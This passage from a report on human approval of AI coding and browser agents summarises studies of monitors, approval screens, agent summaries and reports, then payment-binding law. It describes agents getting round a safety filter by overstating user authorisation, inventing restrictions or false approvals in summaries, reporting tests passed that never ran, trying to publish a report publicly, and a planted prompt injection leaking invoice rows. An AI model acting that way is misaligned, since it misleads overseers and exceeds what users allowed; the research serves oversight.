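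Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used the model. In rare cases, the model got round a safety filter or a faulty permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few more serious ones made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task. Such errors are still bad for an approval system because, although a misreport of the code can be checked against the code, there may be nothing to check the agent's account of what the user allowed against if the system relies on that account.

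A drawback of more honest agents is that reviewers have less reason to check their changes. A developer whose agent misdescribes one change in a thousand is in much the same position as the doctors whose drafts were mostly fine.

### Choices that nobody put to the user

An accurate description can still leave out a choice that the developer would have wanted to make herself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can identify such choices. A monitor here is a model that reviews an agent's work and flags decisions for the user to check. The benchmark, published in October, has three parts with 100 cases each.

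For the part on unstated requirements, Sun and colleagues took software projects that come with a detailed task document, deleted four or five conditions from each document and left the code alone. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the shortened document no longer specifies. In one example, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions in a program that ranks AI models. A different rule can reverse the ranking, and someone who approved the shortened document has not approved either rule.

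For changed behaviour, the team left the document intact and altered the code in five places per project. They accepted an alteration only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test, written to detect that change, failed. In one example, the code originally required an answer to match exactly, and the altered code requires only a similar meaning. The program still runs and prints a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

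The third part uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor has to identify that decision using only the earlier part of the session. In one session, the agent's final clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

All scores run from 0 to 1. Two other AI models graded whether the monitor identified and understood the decision. Other scores, calculated by fixed rules, measure whether it pointed to the right lines of code or the right step in the session.

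Sun and colleagues also tested organising the record into what they call an evidence graph before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software, without AI, splits the code or the session into pieces and notes where each came from. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity, such as a user's request, the agent's actions in response and its reply. Then it links related activities and shows the monitor the parts relevant to the task. The table gives averages over the eight monitor models.

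| Part of AgentMonBench | Understanding the decision, without graph | With graph | Locating the evidence, without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Later objections | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph mostly helped monitors find the right place and helped them less in understanding what the decision meant. Even with the graph, the best model scored only 0.52 at identifying what users later objected to. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

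Sun and colleagues compared short and long sessions for three of the models and found that the task was harder in long ones. Without the graph, these models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 per cent of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 points. Human reviewers also most need help with long sessions, because they are least likely to read those records themselves.

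Sun and colleagues planted the changed behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often agents make such changes on their own. It does show that approving a monitor's list of decisions to check can't yet replace approving the change itself. The list could help reviewers choose which parts of the change to open, and studies of people checking agents' records have begun to test that.

### An agent's notes to itself

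A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, Claude Code and Codex automatically have the model summarize its progress, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Often no person reads it. The summary can include what the user has approved, what still needs approval and what the agent must leave alone, so the user's own decisions can also reach the agent in summarized form.

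Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether limits on a model's actions survive in the summaries it writes. Chu gave small open models invented office and coding tasks, each with a ledger that recorded exactly which actions were allowed, forbidden or in need of approval. After a model wrote its summary, a fresh copy continued the task with only that summary and its general instructions, without the user's request.

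Some summaries contained restrictions that nobody had set. One listed "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" as a next step, although the ledger allowed publishing there without approval. On tasks reserved for the final tests, such invented restrictions appeared in 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of another's. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. In one, a manager had approved renaming something and withdrawn the approval two steps later, but the summary recorded the approval as still in force. These rates are probably too low, because two AI readers had to agree on each case and they read only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

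Chu tested whether the suspect sentences changed anything by restarting each task from the point of the summary and running the next copy four times with the original text and four times with neutral filler in place of those sentences.

- For false approvals, the replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set fell less, from 17 to 11 in 48. Chu had not planned the pooled comparison in advance.
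- For invented restrictions, the main planned test found no clear effect. The next copy asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance. A follow-up found an effect, but a fragile one.

The result may be weak partly because the next copy could reach the same mistaken conclusion from the rest of the summary. In one task, the model had asked to publish to a slightly wrong place name and was refused. Its summary then said that publishing probably needed approval. Even with that sentence removed, the next copy still asked for confirmation in all four runs. It never asked when Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission.

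The easiest remedy was to change the model's standing instructions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval." with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On held-out tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, while requests for necessary approvals barely changed.

The models were small, and larger ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But Chu cites OpenAI's reports of similar problems in its models during training, including a model that followed restrictions the previous copy had invented. Other summaries told the next copy to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI's graders flagged such instructions in 2.15 per cent of one model's training summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's.

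Keeping a record of the user's approvals outside the summary would help, as long as the software checks each action against it. Showing the model the correct permissions was not always enough, because a false approval that Chu planted in the summary still partly overrode them. Software that refuses any action missing from the record does not depend on which text the model follows.

### Tests, undo and sandboxes

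Many programmers would reply that nobody needs to read every change. The agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything outside. Tests show whether the code still works, and version control stores every earlier state of the code, so the developer can undo a mistake. Asylum caseworkers and insurance doctors have no comparable safeguards.

The reply is right for a lot of everyday work. If the shop's agent tries three fixes in a sandbox and throws two away, the developer gains nothing by approving each command. Human approval also added little in Anthropic's test with the planted command, where the testers refused only 6 commands that the automated check had let through.

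Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users were not randomly assigned and an AI model graded the sessions.

The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not assess whether the code does what the developer wanted, which is left to the tests. All 500 of AgentMonBench's altered behaviours passed the existing tests. A test can also pass without testing what it is meant to. In one of five research tasks that Sun and colleagues adapted from real problems, the checks of a connection to an outside service succeeded because the software reused a stored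 reply instead of contacting the service. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Undoing a change is enough only if someone notices the mistake and its effects stayed inside the code. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped it. Had the report been published, deleting it would not have undone the disclosure to anyone who had already read it. The shop can restore its old payment code in a minute, but it would still have to refund every customer it had charged twice in the meantime.

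A sandbox protects other systems while the agent is working, but not after the developer accepts the change and the code goes to customers. Sandboxes also take effort to maintain, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. At the shop, the developer could let the agent run anything in the sandbox. She should read the changed payment code and the clean-up script before either runs on real orders, and write her own test that presses Pay twice.

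## An experiment with four approval screens, and studies of people checking an agent's record

A developer can judge a change to the payment code by reading it. Other requests look harmless but break the user's rules because of something the agent did several steps earlier, as the bakery's Friday payment "to the account on file" did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the November 2026 paper on approval prompts, drew attention to such cases and also reports an experiment on how much a better screen helps.

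### A permitted email that breaks the rules

In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains instructions planted by an attacker, and after reading it the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but approving the request would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

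The researchers call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Showing the exact recipient helps with local violations but not with the auditor's file, where the recipient is correct.

To find cumulative violations, the researchers built a monitor that records every operation the agent performs, with its exact details and effects. The monitor ignores the agent's own description of its work. It also keeps a list of origins for each file. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it:

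origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

The file report.csv has "raw invoice rows" among its origins, and so would any copy of it under another name. The monitor assumes, without checking, that the sensitive text ended up in the new file, so that a sensitive origin can't drop off the list.

The list of origins is not enough to decide the auditor case, because a genuine file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent made the file, and compare the effect of sending it with what the user allowed. It returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. Unknown means the record is incomplete, and the researchers kept it separate so that missing evidence would not count as a sign of safety.

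### What each screen added

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, acted as reviewers. The researchers gave each of them one of four screens and 12 requests to approve or deny, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's rules. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had 12 steps.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
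|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | A conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The same, plus the user's instructions and every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked account | The facts in the full log, organised around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

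In the auditor example, the linked account quotes the user's restriction at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, a statement of the combined effect begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the auditor would receive the attachment. The statement does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. She can open the recorded steps that support the statement.

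Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the short description to the full log, and by a further 8.3 points from the full log to the linked account. Only the second comparison tests the effect of organisation, because those two screens contained the same facts.

It is also the least certain. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow, the order of the requests, and differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the linked account cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so there may be no effect. People using the linked account also did slightly better on questions about what they had seen, with 81.7 per cent correct against 76.7, but that difference could also be zero. They were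 probably faster, by about five seconds per decision.

Even with the linked account, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The screen showed the necessary facts, but some reviewers may have read them without seeing how they fitted together, since participants got about 18 per cent of the comprehension questions wrong. Reading the facts also took effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, the linked account scored 43 and the full log 44, against 27 for the short description.

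Participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the log or the linked account. If the agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a slide and attaches the slide to a calendar invitation, a single statement about the invitation may be too short to make that chain clear. The researchers suggest showing a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step derivation.

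Only 20 participants used each screen, none of them recruited as professional reviewers, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The most important limitation is that half the requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Few real approvers see such a high proportion of violations.

### A thousand requests, ten of them unsafe

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and reviewers behave as the volunteers did.

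| | Short description | Linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe requests refused, of 10 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 990 | about 82 | about 140 |
| Legitimate refusals for each unsafe one stopped | about 18 | about 18 |

With the linked account, reviewers stop about three more unsafe requests and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones, or 19 for each extra unsafe request stopped. If we treat the median times as averages, reviewing also takes about 4.7 hours longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the requests. Three leaks of raw invoices might harm a company far more than 58 delayed emails, but three misplaced calendar entries would not.

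When the bakery's payment summaries were identical, refusals blocked 99 good payments for every bad one. The volunteers were much better at singling out unsafe requests. But with either screen, only about one refusal in 20 would be of an unsafe request, because legitimate requests are so much more common. This holds even though the linked account more than halved the share of unsafe requests that were approved.

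In practice, reviewers who met one violation in 100 requests would probably grow less vigilant, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done, and approve more requests, both safe and unsafe. The figure of 2.4 unsafe approvals is therefore probably too low, and that of 140 refusals too high.

### Letting the monitor block the action

The researchers also tested the monitor without human reviewers. They ran two small open models as agents on tasks that included attacks, and compared approving every request with blocking those the monitor marked as a violation or unknown. With blocking, the number of attacked runs with unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, also out of 120.

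In a separate test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It flagged 5 of 120 harmless requests and returned "unknown" for 2. At those rates, blocking both flagged and unknown requests would let through fewer than one of the ten unsafe requests in the example above and hold up about 58 of the 990 legitimate ones. Both figures are better than the volunteers' results with any screen, though the volunteers judged different cases.

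The monitor needed a complete record to work well. When the researchers removed the links between files and their origins, it caught 48 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Without any memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. When part of the record of the agent's actions was missing, blocking the unknown cases cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77 per cent. The software can decide most of the clear cases, so the researchers would send the unknown ones to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

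A reviewer who reads the linked account also relies on the monitor. In the experiment with volunteers, every statement of the combined effect was correct. If the monitor had failed to connect report.csv with the raw rows, the reviewer would have read a reassuring statement about an ordinary file. The researchers say a future study should give people wrong or incomplete statements and see how many they catch.

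### What people missed in a browser agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that used real outputs from an agent instead of prepared requests. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for the user and keeps a record of its work, with its plan, a written account of each action, summaries and screenshots.

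In the opening study, participants had the agent put a pizza in an online basket, collect tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, all at the same time. They could watch the agent, intervene and correct it as it worked. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

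The wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's written record listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. The browser showed the true contents, but the agent's text was easier to read.

In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

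Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions and tested them in a second study:

- Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes.
- Citation explained the answer in a short text, with links from its statements to screenshots.
- Specification listed what a correct answer would require, whether the agent had met each requirement, and the assumptions it had made.

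The researchers prepared the summaries by hand to see which design was worth building. The summaries followed the agent's account even where it was wrong, so if the agent falsely reported that a requirement was met, the summary showed it as met.

Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with Flowchart, 52 per cent with Citation and 65 per cent with Specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may account for part of the gap. Specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for the other two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can visit the right page and still copy the wrong price.

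For the final study, the researchers built an interface around Specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshot in the full record. Every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much. Judging by the published averages, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new one scored higher only because participants using the ordinary record rejected two correct answers.

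When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the interval runs from almost no increase to a very large one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. A tick looks like the result of an inspection, but here it only repeated the agent's claim to have met the requirement. The linked account carries a similar risk, because its statements would be just as convincing if the monitor behind them were wrong.

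In the final study, participants could search the web themselves, and many redid the task. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

An agent's final report is much shorter than the records in these studies, and it is often all that a busy user reads. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the work such reports cover, using 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, mostly Claude Code.

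A typical session contained 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. A model that read only the report and tried to list the types of action taken scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Any useful report leaves out most of the log, so these figures don't prove that the reporting was bad. Reports were only 1.6 points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a developer can't use the length or detail of a report to tell which sessions went wrong.

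Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the report with the plan that the agent had stated beforehand. They reduced plan, log and report to sequences of action types, such as read, write and run. For each pair they found the longest run of steps that appears in both in the same order, ignoring other steps in between, and divided its length by the number of steps in the report:

drift = (report steps matched in the plan − report steps matched in the log) ÷ steps in the report

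Suppose the online shop's agent plans to read the payment code, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. Its report is "Fixed the double charging and ran the tests", which counts as a write followed by a run. Both steps match the plan but only the write matches the log, so the drift is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

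The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as the agent's actions moved further from the plan. Reports tended to match the log more closely when agents had followed their plans, but tended to match the plan when agents had mostly abandoned it.

Someone who approves a plan at the start and reads a report at the end is reassured to see that the two agree, but this agreement is most misleading in sessions where the agent did something else. The scores are coarse because a typical report has only four claims, and a report can list its steps in the planned order and still be right about the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not think the measure shows any intent to mislead.

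The researchers also checked individual claims by hand. In one report, the agent said that all tests passed, but it had searched the test files without running any tests. In another, the agent reported a new pull request that did not appear in the log. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, a human reader found support in the log for 36, while an AI judge found support for 66. An organisation that used a similar model to check its agents' reports would probably approve too many of them.

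Skipped tests are a problem because people tend to look closely only when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants easily recognised the faulty code when a check had failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

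People who missed the silent defects either ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews, 12 regular users of AI also described being active without checking closely. One of them could have a long exchange with an agent that would look like close supervision in a log but consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked.

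### When a stated reason makes checking easier

An approval prompt can also give the AI's reasons, which many designers hope will help people catch mistakes. Experiments testing this have had conflicting results. The best explanation for the conflict starts with how much effort it takes a person to check an answer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people were asked to find the way out of mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was wrong in a fifth of cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

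In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, it reduced those mistakes. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it is quick to check whether a coloured line crosses a wall. Another condition gave the same route in words, as "left, up, right, up" and so on. People who got this version, which contained the same facts but was harder to check, did no better than people with no explanation.

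When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. A simple version of the rule is that checking pays when

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of checking

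If one bakery payment in 100 went to a wrong account and each error lost £18,000, skipping the check would cost an average of £180 per payment, so a check costing £20 in staff time would be worth making. If the agent improved until only one payment in 1,000 went wrong, the expected loss would fall to £18 and the same check would cost more than it saved. The more reliable the agent, the cheaper a check has to be to be worth making. The manager may also personally lose much less than the bakery does, and so have less reason to check.

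*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. Like the mazes, many famous problems in computing are slow to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

The paper sorts 29 earlier experimental tasks by this test. In 24 of them, the explanation did not enable people to verify the answer, usually because it only listed the factors that had influenced the AI. The explanation did not clearly help the person and the AI together do better than either alone in any of those 24 tasks. In the other five, the explanation enabled verification and the pair did better than either alone. The researchers' own judgment may have made this split neater, since they could see the results when they decided which explanations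 allowed verification. The sorting is also less strict than the theory, because some explanations allow only partial verification. For example, showing a bad route through a maze does not prove that the maze has no good one.

Written reasons from a language model are usually harder to check than a coloured line. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with prepared AI answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67 to 78 per cent, and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 per cent. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

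Links to sources without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68 per cent. Adding an explanation to the links pushed agreement with wrong answers back up to 77 per cent. People who opened a link were right in 60 per cent of cases, against 49 per cent for those who didn't, though they may have been more careful to begin with. But 189 of the 308 never opened any. The links also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong.

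Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers in 70 per cent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent.

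A newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), compared several kinds of explanation. In it, 125 school leavers judged an AI's answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

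| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided reasons persuade people without informing them, and that only reasons for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning text did help people tell them apart, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw it had the same overall accuracy as those who saw the two-sided reasons, 60.4 per cent.

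People given two-sided reasons did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal. But each condition had only 100 judgements of wrong answers (25 people judging four each), so the drop from 54 to 47 per cent is about seven judgements and could be chance. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. They called the one-sided reasons helpful most often, in 83 per cent of cases, but people given those reasons accepted the most wrong answers.

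Omissions remain a problem for every kind of written reason. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that missing steps were the hardest to detect. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

The bakery's prompt gave one reason for its payment: "Matches the purchase order." This is more persuasive than helpful to the manager, because the purchase order is not on the screen. If the two documents were side by side, she could confirm the match in seconds, but she would still overpay by £900 because the late delivery is recorded in a different document.

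Asking the agent for reasons against the payment might bring up the delivery, but only if the agent had compared the delivery note with the contract. An agent that missed the date while preparing the payment may well miss it again when asked for objections. A more reliable design would have ordinary software take the due date and the delivery date from the records and show them on every payment, whether or not the agent marks them as relevant. The manager could then see that the flour came ten days late, and would only need to know about the seven-day clause.

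## Payments: tying the approval to the amount and the payee

A better screen protects the bakery only if its bank sends the transfer the manager reviewed. When the agent restarted her payment after a time-out, the bank sent a different one. Cryptographers have worked on problems like this since the 1990s, and since 2019 European law has required banks to guard against them in many online payments. Both the cryptographic methods and the law rely on binding the approval to the exact action.

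### One changed digit

A bank and its software supplier could build a binding in five steps:

1. Before asking for approval, the software writes the payment in a fixed form: the currency, the amount in pence, the account and a payment number, always in the same order.
2. It computes a hash of that record, a short fingerprint that changes when the record changes.
3. The manager's phone shows her the amount and the account from the same record. If she approves, the phone signs the hash with a secret key that the agent cannot use.
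4. Just before paying, the bank writes the transfer it is about to make in the same fixed form and computes the hash again.
5. The bank pays if the two hashes match and the signature is hers. Otherwise it refuses.

The fixed form is necessary because a computer treats "£17,100" and "17100.00" as different text. Without it, a harmless difference in formatting would block a valid payment.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but you can see the principle by writing the amount in pence, followed by the last four digits of the account, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

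| Transfer | Digits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Approved: £17,100 to 4471 | 17100004471 | 86 |
| One digit changed: £17,100 to 4477 | 17100004477 | 92 |
| The account in the email: £17,100 to 9026 | 17100009026 | 82 |
| Another account: £17,100 to 4568 | 17100004568 | 86 |

The manager's approval is tied to the remainder 86. If one digit of the account changes and the bank gets 92, it refuses to pay. Changing a single digit always changes the remainder, which is why IBANs, the international account numbers common in Europe, include two check digits calculated using remainders from division by 97. Remainders catch typing errors, but a thief could look for another account that also gives 86, such as 4568. About one account in 97 would work. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values and is designed to make it impractical to find a second record with the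 same value.

The payment number stops the agent from using one approval twice. If the first attempt went through despite the time-out, the bank will find that it has already made a payment with that number and refuse the second attempt.

The record also has to include everything that determines what will happen. For the developer's command "python cleanup.py", the software would have to hash the script as well as the command. Otherwise, the approval would still be valid after the agent rewrote the script.

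### Signing data, judging a display

The manager can't judge a payment from the number 86. She decides from the words and figures on her phone, but her signature covers the data behind them, so she has to trust the phone to show that data accurately.

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, of the security company Cryptomathic, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, in 1998, according to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* A system with this property lets a person sign only what the screen showed, and the company can demonstrate this later. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one possible representation of them. For example, a contract file could contain a field that displays one price today and another next month, and the signature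 would remain valid because the bits hadn't changed.

One remedy is to allow signatures only on simple formats such as plain text, which cannot change their own appearance. Another is a trusted viewing program, but it would have to open every type of document that anyone might sign. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system that adds a person's signature only with her consent, and only to the document she can see.

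All of these designs depend on the device that runs them. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that people often sign on devices they do not control, and that others may have a strong financial motive to tamper with them. A device that malfunctions, by accident or by design, can make someone liable for a document she never agreed to, or let her escape liability for one she did agree to.

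### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft on 21 February 2025. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea.

The crypto exchange Bybit appeared to be making a routine transfer of customers' funds from its cold wallet, which is kept offline for safety, to an internet-connected one. Several staff had to sign the transaction, but the data they signed let thieves take the money. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the separate hardware devices that store their signing keys.

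A check like the bank's in step 5 could not have stopped this theft, because the signatures were genuine and matched the data. The problem was that the data did not match what the signers believed they were approving. Whether they were careless or uninformed depends on what the device could show them. If it displayed the details in plain words, they should have read them, but most people could not have understood a long string of code.

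Cryptocurrency users call this "blind signing". The theft strengthened wallet makers' existing push for "clear signing", in which the device itself translates the data into readable terms, such as the amount, the recipient and any change in who controls the wallet. The signer then approves the translation, and so relies on whoever wrote it.

### What European banks must bind

An amount and an account number are much easier to display faithfully than a contract, and European law makes banks do so. The rule, called dynamic linking, is Article 5 of an EU regulation from 2018, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. Strong customer authentication means checking the payer's identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a phone. When the payer passes the check, the system generates an authentication code, which serves as proof of her approval.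 The first paragraph of Article 5 sets four requirements:

| Clause | What the bank must ensure | In the bakery's payment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The payer is aware of the amount and the payee | The phone shows £17,100 and the mill's account |
| (b) | The code is specific to that amount and payee | The code covers this transfer and no other |
| (c) | The code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee she originally agreed to | The bank compares them before paying |
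| (d) | Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code | Paying £17,101, or paying 4477, needs a new approval |

The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) explains that lawmakers did not prescribe a technology, so a bank can use digital signatures, one-time passwords or something similar. A question in the European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* describes a bank texting the payer the amount, information about the payee and a code. The payer checks the details before using the code.

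Article 5's second paragraph requires the bank to protect the amount, the payee and the information shown to the payer from tampering at every stage. A bank that correctly bound the code to the amount and payee but let an intruder change what the screen showed would break this rule.

Its third paragraph covers two special cases. When a payer lets a business block a sum on her card, as is common at petrol stations and hotels, the code must be specific to the blocked amount. When she approves a batch of payments together, the code must be specific to the total and the payees.

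A bank that does only what the batch rule requires leaves a gap. Suppose the bakery's manager approves £17,100 for the mill and £900 for an electrician, and the agent then swaps the two amounts. The total is still £18,000 and the payees are the same, so a code tied only to those would remain valid. Hashing the whole file would close the gap, even for a very large batch. But a question to the EBA mentions batches with thousands of account numbers, and a manager is unlikely to read every line of such a batch before approving it.

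EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* addresses another question, whether the code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If it covered only the last four digits, about one account in 10,000 would be accepted as the mill's.

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules but is keeping dynamic linking. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a link to "a specific amount and a specific payee" for payment orders placed remotely. For some contactless payments by phone, banks may use other measures with an identical effect. The EBA must draft new detailed standards within a year of the regulation taking effect.

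The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote around 14 December. If publication follows early in 2027, most of the rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

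### When an AI agent does the shopping

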